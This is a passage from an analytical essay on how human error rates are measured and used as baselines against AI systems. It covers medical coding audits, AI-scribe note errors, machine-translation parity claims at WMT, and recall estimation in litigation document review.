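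Scores also depend on how reviewers treat unnecessary codes. If a coder enters one correct code and two that don't belong, the reviewer can ignore the extra codes and award 100%, or subtract them and arrive at minus 100%. ICD10monitor's author says her firm stopped using negative scores. Bassett describes another method, in which an auditor started each chart at 100 points and took off one per error. The pass mark was 95, so a chart could have five errors and still pass.

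There is little evidence that coders ever met the target. HFMA's *Raising Red Flags for Coder Quality in ICD-10* (2016), by the head of a medical coding company, states without a source that coders maintained accuracy of 95% or better under ICD-9. The studies from the 1980s that O'Malley and colleagues reviewed found average error rates of around 20%. *Benchmarking variation in coding accuracy across the United States* (2003), a survey of information managers, comes closer to supporting the claim. About 87% of the managers reported that fewer than 5% of their records contained a serious error. But the managers reported on their own institutions, and the survey counted only errors large enough to change the payment group.

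Thelian told Bassett that in 27 years of auditing she had seen perhaps five clients with an error rate of 5% or lower. Her clients may have been worse than average, since organisations with problems have more reason to hire a consultant. HFMA's accuracy figures for ICD-10 are also below the target. About 150 coders tested in January 2016, soon after American hospitals switched to ICD-10, averaged 86% on hospital stays, 84% on emergency visits and 80% on other outpatient care. At one health system, 37 coders averaged between 53% and 67%, and they tended to add two to eight codes per case that didn't belong.

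These figures also make a poor baseline, because the coders were still learning the new system and the article doesn't explain how the test was scored. But they do show that taking 95% as the human rate would be misleading.

### Different codes that are both acceptable

*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and software coded the lists of diagnoses from 100 letters written by a rheumatology department in Salford, England. Two rheumatologists and a commercial program, IMO's Concept Tagger, each coded the lists independently. They used SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 100,000 codes for diagnoses and other findings, so the results don't transfer directly to ICD coding.

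The two doctors chose exactly the same code or codes for 73% of the diagnoses. Four rheumatologists then agreed on a reference answer for each of 102 diagnoses, with an outside physician to settle disputes. The rheumatologists also rated whether each coder's answer was good, acceptable or not acceptable. On average, they rated 98% of the doctors' answers and 88% of the software's as good or acceptable.

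Both results can be true because an exact match is a much stricter test. SNOMED CT arranges its codes in a hierarchy, from general to specific. If one coder chooses "tendinitis of the shoulder" and another chooses "disorder of a tendon in the shoulder region", the codes are two steps apart and don't match, but either might be adequate. The panel accepted the code "tenosynovitis" for a description that also gave the location.

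| Out of 100 diagnoses | Doctors | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Same code as the reference | 78 | 62 |
| Different code, rated good | 7 | 13 |
| Rated acceptable | 12 | 14 |
| Rated not acceptable | 2 | 12 |

(Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100.)

Under the halving rule, the doctors' 27% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 13.5%. That is correct if only one code counts as right, and the doctors did differ from the reference 22% of the time. But the panel often accepted more than one code, so the rule doesn't give a minimum for how often the doctors' codes were unusable.

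Distance in the hierarchy is only a rough guide to whether a mistake matters. The panel rejected "disorder of colon" as too vague for "mild colitis", although it is one step from the correct code. Almost a third of the codes rated acceptable were more than three steps from the reference.

The scoring standard also changes how the software compares with the doctors. The software missed the exact code 38% of the time and the doctors 22%, so it made 1.7 times as many errors. It gave unacceptable answers 12% of the time, against 2% for one doctor and 3% for the other, or four to six times as many. Counting only unacceptable answers as errors therefore narrows the gap in percentage points but widens it in relative terms. Del-Pinto and colleagues conclude that the software did nearly as well as people, though a hospital that has to find and correct the unacceptable codes might disagree.

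The software also made some errors of a different kind. In a note about a heart attack, it interpreted "RAD", which apparently referred to an artery, as reactive airway disease, and wrongly attributed a lung condition to the patient.

The comparison probably favours the doctors somewhat, because both coders sat on the panel that wrote the reference answers and rated the codes, and the panel could see their codes when it chose the answers. However, one of the paper's authors worked for the company that made the software, which could have biased the comparison the other way. Neither doctor was a professional coder, and the program is older than current language models. The 98% human baseline comes from two rheumatologists coding short lists from their own specialty. Finding the diagnoses in a long hospital record is harder.

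When a description contained several conditions, the doctors matched each other exactly only 8% of the time, and the software never matched the reference. The sample had few such descriptions, but hospital stays often involve several conditions, so the overall averages may overstate how well doctors and software would do on them.

### Billing codes as reference answers

Many tests of automatic coding use the codes a hospital has already submitted instead of using a panel. MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, includes these codes, and researchers have used it widely to train and test coding systems. It provides tens of thousands of reference answers at no extra cost. In 2023, Del-Pinto and colleagues put the accuracy of automatic coding at around 60%.

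They also cite a 2020 paper by Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, which showed that MIMIC-III is significantly under-coded, meaning that the records support diagnoses the hospital didn't code. Even careful coders can leave diagnoses out, because hospitals decide how many to code and some systems set a maximum. The Alberta emergency records have room for ten. A coder who has found enough diagnoses to justify the payment may also have little reason to continue.

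Suppose a record supports ten codes and the hospital billed for seven of them. A system that finds all ten has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 70%, because the test counts the three additional correct codes as errors. Another system has learned from past records which diagnoses the hospital's coders usually leave out. It outputs only the seven billed codes and scores 100% on both measures, even though it misses three correct codes.

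Wrong codes have a similar effect. If the hospital billed a urinary tract infection as septicaemia, a system loses credit for coding the infection correctly and gains credit for repeating the hospital's error. Systems trained on the same hospital's records are especially likely to share its errors.

A test of this kind also has no human baseline, because the hospital's coders would score 100% by definition. Other coders given the same records would score lower, but the codes alone don't show how much lower. A system that matches 60% of the hospital's codes would look good if new coders matched 50% and poor if they matched 80%. The re-coding studies contain figures near both, but those figures come from other hospitals and mostly cover only the main diagnosis.

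The new coders would also need the same documents as the AI system. If the hospital's coder had the entire record but the system gets only the discharge summary, some reference codes may be impossible to find. The test would then count gaps in the summary as errors by the system.

Researchers could adapt the design that Zhang and colleagues used. Specialists would check the codes from the hospital's coders and from the AI system against the same records, without knowing which codes came from which source. If the AI system assigned a code that the hospital left out, the code would count as correct if the record supports it. The specialists make mistakes too, so two of them should separately review at least part of the sample.

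### Errors in notes written by AI

Medical coders rely on doctors' documentation, some of which AI systems now write. An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor is supposed to check and sign it. If the note leaves out a diagnosis the doctor stated aloud, a coder working from it can't code that diagnosis.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. The researchers wrote 40 of these, and the rest were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients or American outpatient encounters. The scribes produced 565 notes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times for possible errors and rated 5,898 of its findings important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these findings against the transcript, with instructions to reject any finding they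 had a defensible reason to reject. A third model settled their disagreements.

The reviewers upheld 618 findings, in 31.3% of the notes. Some findings describe the same mistake, so the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. One note recorded half the correct dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug.

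These products were not connected to hospital records, which would usually give a scribe the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the result depended on the reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, covering 1,295 possible errors, with a more lenient instruction. The new instruction was to uphold a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before signing, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

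| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instruction. Even under the same strict instruction, changing the model doubled the share of notes with an error. A company could truthfully report either that 72% of these notes had no verified error or that almost all of them had at least one.

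The instruction also affected which errors counted. In the full set, the strict reviewers upheld 32.2% of the findings about wrong doses or measurements, which they could check against the transcript. They upheld only 6.1% of the alleged omissions, because deciding whether a note should have mentioned something takes judgement. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld in the sample rose from 4.3% under the strict instruction to 88.5% under the lenient one. The effect of the instruction may help explain why omissions make up 23.1% of the errors in this census but 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people, though the products also differed.

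Checks by clinicians don't settle which standard is right. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and a clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also accepted all 13 findings in their samples that the strict reviewers had rejected, without knowing which ones those were. Their judgments were therefore closer to the lenient standard, but this could be because clinicians tend to accept an error once someone has pointed it out, and Fox and colleagues say their test can't rule this out. They cite another study in which ten clinicians agreed only weakly on whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, with a coefficient of 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa's.

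### Errors in notes written by doctors

The census covered only notes written by AI, so the 31.3% figure doesn't show whether AI scribes are more or less accurate than doctors. Fox and colleagues cite several comparisons with notes written by people and give the human results for two of them, and people did better in both.

Palm and colleagues (2025) had raters judge AI and physician notes for the same encounters. The raters found hallucinations, meaning content without a basis in the encounter, in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'. Palm and colleagues worked for the company that made the AI product, which makes the unfavorable result more credible. But the raters only answered yes or no to whether a note contained a hallucination, so a trivial addition counted the same as an invented allergy, and omissions didn't count.

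Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 products with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note gave the human notes higher scores on every aspect of quality. The study adapted its rating scale from one on which two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.07 in a 2017 study of emergency department notes. Averaging over thirty raters removes much of that noise, but the scores still don't measure error rates, because clumsy writing can lower them as well as mistakes.

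The 31% that Palm and colleagues reported for AI notes is close to the census's 31.3% only by coincidence. Palm and colleagues counted one type of error in their company's notes, while Fox and colleagues counted many types in three other products, by a different standard. If changing one instruction can move the share of notes with an error from 28% to 97%, a human figure from a different review, such as Palm and colleagues' 20%, can't serve as a baseline for the census.

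Fox and colleagues have published their prompts and procedure, so other researchers could apply them to notes that doctors write about the same consultations. But a doctor, unlike a scribe, can see a rash and record it without mentioning it aloud, and a reviewer who has only the transcript would count it as invented. The comparison would be fairer if reviewers had video of the consultation or doctors said every finding aloud.

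## Translation

Two good translators rarely translate a sentence the same way. A German sentence about a prescription could become "On Tuesday the doctor prescribed him 40 milligrams" or "The doctor put him on 40 milligrams on Tuesday", and both are correct. Character and word error rates are of little use for translation because they would count every difference in wording as a mistake. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) notes that even an error-free reference translation is only one of many valid answers.

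To count a translator's errors, someone has to compare the translation with the original and decide what is wrong and how serious each error is. The human error rate therefore depends on the scheme for marking errors and on the people who apply it.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Translation researchers treat Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) as the most rigorous evaluation scheme. A rater, usually a professional translator, marks each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity. The categories have two levels, such as accuracy/mistranslation or fluency/grammar. The severity is minor or major, and some versions add "critical". Each error carries a fixed number of penalty points. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), for example, assigns 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 10 to a critical one. Other versions also vary the penalty by category.

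Suppose the original is "Die Ärztin verschrieb ihm am Dienstag 40 Milligramm" and the translation is "On Thursday the doctor prescribed him 40 milligram".

| Marked text | Problem | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The original has Tuesday | Accuracy/mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| milligram | Should be plural | Fluency/grammar | Minor | 1 |

The sentence gets 6 penalty points. Two other raters, also fluent in both languages, might score it differently. One might add a minor error because "Ärztin" means a female doctor and the translation doesn't show that, for a total of 7. The other might decide that the day hardly matters in this text and count it as a minor error, for a total of 2.

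Researchers average the points over all the segments in a test, where a segment is a sentence or a paragraph. Some also report the share of segments with at least one error. This share rises with segment length, just as the share of patients with a coding error rises with the number of codes per patient.

### The 2018 parity claim

About a year and a half after claiming human parity in speech recognition, Microsoft made the same claim for translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defines parity statistically. Raters score the machine's translations and people's translations of the same texts, and the machine has reached parity if the scores don't differ significantly. A smaller test makes parity easier to reach, because it is less likely to find a significant difference. The result also depends on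 who the raters are, how much of the text they see and which texts the test contains.

Some of the Chinese news in Microsoft's test had been translated from English. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) separated it from the news originally written in Chinese. On the original Chinese texts, the human translations were significantly better than the system's, both in the paper's own evaluation and in its reanalysis of Microsoft's. Microsoft's system had scored higher on the translated texts, presumably because they kept some of the structure of English and were easier to translate back.

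Toral and colleagues also compared professional translators with non-experts as raters. The professionals agreed with each other more and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations.

In the same year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the effect of context in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* Raters compared human and machine translations of single sentences and of whole documents, and their preference for the human translations was stronger for whole documents. Some errors are invisible in a single sentence. For example, Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a system has to supply one, and "he arrived on Monday" looks correct until the reader knows that the previous sentence was about a woman.

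*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) brought several of these critics together. It found that the choice of raters, the context available to them and the way the reference translations had been made all affected the result. It also found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's.

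Accounting for the origin of the texts most clearly changed the verdict, because it reversed Microsoft's result without any new ratings. Using professional raters and whole documents then widened the gap.

Evaluations run by WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, led to similar claims. In 2018, a system translating English into Czech significantly outscored the human translation. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues recount that WMT's organisers warned against calling this human parity and noted that raters had reported ill-formed human translations.

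In 2019 there were claims that machine translation had matched or surpassed human translation for English to German, English to Russian and German to English. Raters had judged each German to English translation against a human reference translation. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, pointed out that a second human translation could lose marks under this method just for being worded differently from the reference. When he repeated the evaluation with more context, more proficient raters and no reference translation, the results supported only the claim of parity for English to German.

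### How many errors human translations contain

WMT had relied partly on crowd workers, who gave each translation an overall score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators used MQM to mark errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 evaluation, with the full document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' and clearly favoured the human translations. Both groups judged the same translations, so the difference came from the raters and the method. Because the study changed both at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

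WMT has since used MQM for some language pairs each year. Its raters have marked errors in the human translation as well as the machine translations, without assuming the human one is correct. Kim and colleagues compiled the results for 2022 to 2024.

| Year and language pair | Human translation's rank | Segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English to German (two translations) | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
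| 2022 English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 English to German (two translations) | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

The share of segments with an error is a kind of human error rate, but it is a poor measure of how good a translation is. The Spanish translation had the lowest share but ranked eighth, while the Chinese translation of 2022 had an error in 86% of its segments and ranked first. Three raters marked that Chinese set, which gave them more chances to find errors. Kim and colleagues warn that scores from different years can't be compared, because the raters, guidelines and texts changed. Ranks are safer to compare,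 because the same evaluation scored both the human and the machine translations.

Some errors were serious. In the three sets with a separate category for names, wrong names made up 2.6% to 14.7% of the errors in the human translations. In every set, translators added content that wasn't in the original.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. For 2024, their conclusion is based on three language pairs. WMT's main evaluation that year used a simpler marking scheme on 11 pairs, and the human translation was in the top group for seven of them.

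### Human translations against systems in 2025

The 2025 evaluation included a human translation for 15 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six. For 13 of the pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simplified form of MQM. They marked each error as minor or major, then scored the segment from 0 to 100.

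The table shows average scores. A rank such as 9–11 means neighbouring systems' scores didn't differ significantly. The last column is the correlation between raters who scored the same texts, where 1 would mean their scores rose and fell exactly together.

| Language pair | Human rank | Human score | Best system's score | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 0.96 |
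| English to Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 | 0.53 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0.69 |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 0.28 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 0.85 |
| English to Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.17 |
| English to Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 | one rater |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 | 0.35 |
| English to Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 0.64 |
| English to Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 0.57 |
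| Czech to German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 | one rater |
| English to Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 0.36 |
| English to Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 0.23 |

The human translation came first for Japanese to Chinese and tied for first with two systems for English to Korean, the two language pairs scored with full MQM. The strongest system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the human translation on 10 of the 15 pairs. Newer models have since overtaken it.

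People did best in Icelandic and Estonian, which have little training data, but also in Japanese, so the size of the language doesn't fully explain the results. Differences between translation agencies may partly explain them. Professional agencies produced most of the human translations, but a different sponsor paid for each language pair, and the agencies varied too. The Russian rank shows how one commissioned translation compared with machine translations, and another agency's translation might have ranked first or fifteenth.

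WMT also chose hard texts. For news, social media posts and speech, the organisers used a model to predict which texts would be translated worst, and kept those. They then had raters judge the half of the test on which the systems' translations differed most. The systems, and perhaps the translators, would therefore probably score higher on ordinary text. WMT organiser Tom Kocmi told Slator, a trade publication, that translators also struggled with fatigue, time pressure and a ban on starting from a machine's draft. He called claims of human parity unreliable.

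The raters also had limits. The low correlations for Japanese and Chinese matter less than they seem, because about 40 people rated each of those pairs and their individual differences partly average out. The two raters for English to Ukrainian correlated well but spent an average of 23 seconds on each segment, or 0.3 seconds per word of the original. That is about ordinary reading speed, though they had to read two texts and mark errors. For Maasai, a professional translation scored less than 10 out of 100 and the raters' scores were nearly unrelated to each other, so the 0.2-point difference between the human and Gemini means very little, even though it was statistically significant.

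A researcher with experience as a translator checked the official Serbian ratings and found that the raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as wrong. She then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents. The human translation did somewhat better than in the official results but was still clearly worse than Gemini's. Of the 15 segments with no errors, seven came from Gemini, five from a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT and three from the human translators.

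She also marked passages that were exceptionally well translated, meaning idiomatic and true to the meaning without following the original's wording. These made up about 4% of the human translation, a slightly larger share than in Gemini's. A mid-ranked system, GemTrans, had the most (5.7%), but it also made many grammatical errors. Schemes such as MQM only subtract points, so a dull translation without errors scores higher than a brilliant one with a minor error.

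### Translating from scratch or correcting a draft

WMT (2026) announced that it would encourage translators to post-edit (correct a machine's draft) and that many language pairs would have no human translation. If a post-edited translation beats a system's, that shows a translator can still improve on a machine's draft, but not that the translator would have beaten the system without the draft.

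Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the 2026 results from WMT's published ratings. Across the 16 language pairs they studied, human translation from scratch ranked first of 44 systems. Post-edited translation ranked eighth when all segments were weighted equally, but second when all documents were.

The gap between eighth and second comes mostly from speech. Each spoken document was a single segment, whereas a software document could have dozens. In the part of the data that Kanojia and colleagues broke down by type of text, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Post-edited translations of speech scored 83.4, against 79.7 for other texts, while machines did worst on speech. Counting by document therefore favours people, because it gives speech more weight.

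The first place for translation from scratch is weaker evidence than it seems. Only six of the 16 language pairs had any human translation, and those six include Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where people had also won in 2025. The systems were rated on other pairs too, so their overall average and the human one don't cover the same texts. Kanojia and colleagues treat the overall ranking as descriptive only.

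Raters also marked more errors in translations done from scratch, but fewer major ones, so the comparison depends heavily on how much weight a major error gets.

| Per segment | From scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Major errors | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Points if a major error costs 5 | 2.42 | 2.25 |
| Points if a major error costs 10 | 3.92 | 4.05 |

With a major error at 5 points, post-editing looks slightly better. At 10 points, translation from scratch does. The order changes at about 8 points, and no measurement can tell a buyer whether a wrong date is worth five clumsy phrases or ten. (The two kinds of translation didn't cover exactly the same segments, so the small gaps themselves shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

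### People and automatic metrics on the same scale

Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers mostly score translations with programs called automatic metrics. Researchers judge a metric by how closely its scores agree with human ratings. That agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a second person's ratings would have agreed. Kanojia and colleagues, for instance, found that when people preferred one translation of a segment to another, three widely used metrics scored the preferred one higher 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

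In 2025 Lorenzo Proietti, Stefano Perrella and Roberto Navigli supplied the missing human baseline in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* They scored metrics and human raters in the same way, against a reference set of ratings from other humans. The best metrics often ranked level with or above the human raters. Freitag and colleagues had already found that some metrics agreed with professional translators better than crowd workers did.

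This doesn't mean the metrics judge translations as well as people do. A metric can agree with raters more than they agree with each other simply by being consistent, as simulations by Richie and colleagues showed for other labelling tasks. Once metrics agree with the reference ratings as well as a second rater does, a better metric may score lower, because those ratings contain mistakes too. Proietti and his co-authors urge caution about the finding and ask whether the field can still measure improvement.

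A stronger reason for caution is that automatic metrics can mislead when developers optimise for them. In 2025 Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on these metrics in all but one of the evaluated language pairs. Human raters placed it fifth in Icelandic and between eighth and twelfth in Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because its developers had used similar metrics to train it.

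Kanojia and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. For about 145 of 3,277 documents, the selected translation was in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. A person who knew the target language would be unlikely to make that mistake. After they fixed it, their main metric, MetricX, still rated the translation model TranslateGemma above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But human raters gave TranslateGemma's selected translations an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 79 and 81 for the other two.

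Metrics that compare a translation with a human reference are also affected by mistakes in the reference. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with other names, the higher-scoring system changed in up to 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons between nine systems.

Automatic judges can also misjudge human translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that ranked the 2026 translations without seeing a reference. It gave post-edited translations the best average rank of any entry (1.3) and translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the model may reward polish, or may penalise translations that depart from the structure of the original. Human raters put translation from scratch first overall, which favours the second explanation, although the two rankings cover somewhat different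 language pairs. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that a system had overtaken human translators when it had only stayed closer to the source.

### Ordinary commercial translation

Agencies were paid to produce most of the WMT translations, but Kocmi and colleagues note that these don't necessarily get the same checking as sworn translations for official use or published books. The texts were also chosen to be difficult, and in 2025 the translators couldn't start from a machine's draft, as many commercial translators now do. Using WMT's error counts as the error rate of a company's translated manuals would therefore mean applying a figure measured on different texts and under different working conditions.

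Certification exams count errors, but they test a person working alone under a time limit, whereas a second translator may check a commercial translation before the customer sees it. The pass rate also reflects candidates who fail and never work as translators. The pass mark is a poor estimate of professional translators' error rate too, because it is the largest number of errors the examiners will tolerate, and a successful candidate may have made far fewer.

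An agency's quality audits come closer to measuring translators' usual error rate, because they can examine work that customers received. But an audit that checks mainly new translators, or jobs that customers complained about, will overstate that rate. An auditor who sees only the translation and not the original will miss a wrong date in a fluent sentence. A contract that allows, say, 10 error points per 1,000 words gives only a guaranteed maximum, not a measured rate.

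WMT's results can support or undermine a vendor's claim that its system is "as accurate as a professional translator" only for the languages and texts that WMT tested. Manuals, contracts and web pages make up much of professional translation. Testing the claim for that work requires a sample of it, with the same raters marking the human and machine versions without knowing which is which.

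## Document review in litigation

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other during a stage called discovery. A request might cover every document about the shredding of records. The company that receives it has to search its emails, contracts and spreadsheets and hand over the documents that fit, which lawyers call responsive, except for privileged ones such as confidential legal advice. Large cases can involve millions of documents. Companies used to have lawyers read them all, but many now use technology-assisted review, in which people label some of the documents and a program learns from those labels which others are probably responsive.

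The most serious mistake in document review is to discard a responsive document, and nobody normally reads the discarded documents again. This makes recall (the share of responsive documents that the review selected) much harder to measure than precision (the share of selected documents that are responsive). Lawyers can check precision by rereading what they are about to hand over, but they can't calculate recall without knowing how many responsive documents they missed.

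### Estimating recall from the discard pile

Lawyers can estimate that number with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive. Suppose a review correctly selects 8,100 responsive documents and discards 90,000 others. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 45 responsive ones.

1. Elusion is 45 ÷ 1,500, or 3%.
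2. The discard pile therefore contains about 0.03 × 90,000 = 2,700 responsive documents.
3. Recall is about 8,100 ÷ (8,100 + 2,700), or 75%.

With a sample of this size, the 95% margin of error for elusion is about 0.9 percentage points, so recall could be between about 70% and 81%.

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. An elusion rate of 3% can go with recall of 55%, 75% or 95%, as Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, an article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). With the same 2,700 misses, the review in the example would have had recall of 55% if it had found 3,300 responsive documents, and 95% if it had found 51,300.

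A review may have missed many responsive documents even if a sample of those it set aside as non-responsive contains none. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a sample of n documents contains no responsive ones, their true share could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. After 300 documents without a hit, elusion could be 1%, or 900 documents in a pile of 90,000. If the review had found only 900 responsive documents, its recall could be as low as 50%.

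Lawyers can also sample the whole collection instead of the discard pile. In a hypothetical case from Ahmadia and colleagues, senior attorneys read 1,600 documents from a collection of a million, without knowing how the review had classified them. They find 400 responsive documents, of which the review had selected 350, so recall is 87.5%, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points.

Both methods depend on the accuracy of the people who read the sample. In the elusion example, if they wrongly mark 1% of nonresponsive documents as responsive, about 15 of the 45 documents they marked responsive are mistakes, and recall is about 82%. If they instead overlook a quarter of the responsive documents, the sample contains 60, and recall is about 69%. An accurate estimate of recall therefore requires the readers' error rate, which few legal teams have.

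### How much searchers think they have found

An early and heavily cited measurement comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). According to *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), skilled paralegals in that study had to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests in a legal matter. They ran keyword searches, reviewed the results and searched again until they believed they had reached 75%. Their average recall was 20%, and their precision was 79%.

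The paralegals only saw the documents their keywords retrieved and probably never opened most of the ones they missed, so the share they missed isn't an error rate for reading documents. Blair and Maron argued that the searchers couldn't have done much better even if they had known how much was missing. Gerard Salton, a researcher in information retrieval, disagreed. He thought broader searches would have found more, though a larger share of the results would have been irrelevant.

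The experiment is better evidence that people can't tell how much they have missed. Dostert and Kelly found similar evidence in a 2009 experiment. Most participants thought they had found roughly 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

### Reviewing the same documents again

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) measured how consistently people judge documents they have read. Verizon had reviewed a large collection of documents for the US Department of Justice, which was examining Verizon's merger with MCI. Two new teams of professional reviewers, A and B, each read a random sample of 5,000 of these documents.

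Grossman and Cormack calculated the overlap between each pair of reviews, which is the number of documents both reviews selected divided by the number at least one selected. Like kappa, overlap gives reviewers little credit for agreeing on the many irrelevant documents. The overlap was 28.1% between the two new teams, 16.3% between team A and the original review, and 15.8% between team B and the original.

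The two new teams disagreed on 1,487 documents, or about 30% of the sample. If each document has one right answer, their average error rate was at least 15%, by the halving rule. Oot, one of the researchers and a senior litigator at Verizon, then decided which team was right on each disputed document. He knew the case but had not taken part in the original review.

Grossman and Cormack used the teams' shared answer as the reference where the teams had agreed, and his decision where they had not. The researchers themselves had used the original review as the reference and had also tested two technology-assisted systems, C and D.

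| Team | Recall and precision against Oot's decisions | Recall and precision against the original review |
|---|---|---|
| A, people | 77.1% and 60.9% | 48.8% and 19.7% |
| B, people | 83.6% and 55.5% | 52.9% and 18.3% |
| C, technology-assisted | no valid comparison | 45.8% and 27.1% |
| D, technology-assisted | no valid comparison | 52.7% and 29.5% |

Team A's precision was 61% or 20%, depending on whose answers count as correct. The published figures imply that Verizon originally handed over about 490 of the sampled documents, whereas about 950 were relevant according to Oot's decisions and the teams' shared answers. Either the original review missed around half of the relevant documents or the new reviews applied a broader standard. The Justice Department accepted the original production, but it could not see the documents Verizon left out.

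The higher recall figures are probably too high, because a document that both new teams overlooked counts as irrelevant. The systems' lead in precision over the teams is also hard to interpret, since it is much smaller than the effect of changing the reference. (One of the systems had used Oot's decisions, so the researchers couldn't fairly score it against them.)

### Manual review of the Enron emails

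Grossman and Cormack then made a more direct comparison, using data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual test of search methods that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, and research teams could answer them with any combination of people and software.

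The organisers built the reference answers for each request in three steps:

1. Law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents and marked each one as responsive or not.
2. The research teams saw these answers and could appeal any that they thought were wrong.
3. A senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, ruled on the appeals. Answers that nobody appealed stood.

Grossman and Cormack scored the first readers against the final answers and estimated how the readers would have done on the whole collection. They compared the readers with the entries from two teams, the University of Waterloo and the legal search company H5.

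| Request, and who did the manual review | Manual recall | Manual precision | Technology-assisted recall | Technology-assisted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions, students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 91.2% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule, students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts, professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents, professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
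| Football and gambling, professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Average | 59.3% | 31.7% | 76.7% | 84.7% |

Technology-assisted review had much higher precision than human review on four of the five requests. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, but the differences in recall were significant for the requests about financial forecasts and document destruction. People did as well as the technology on the request about football.

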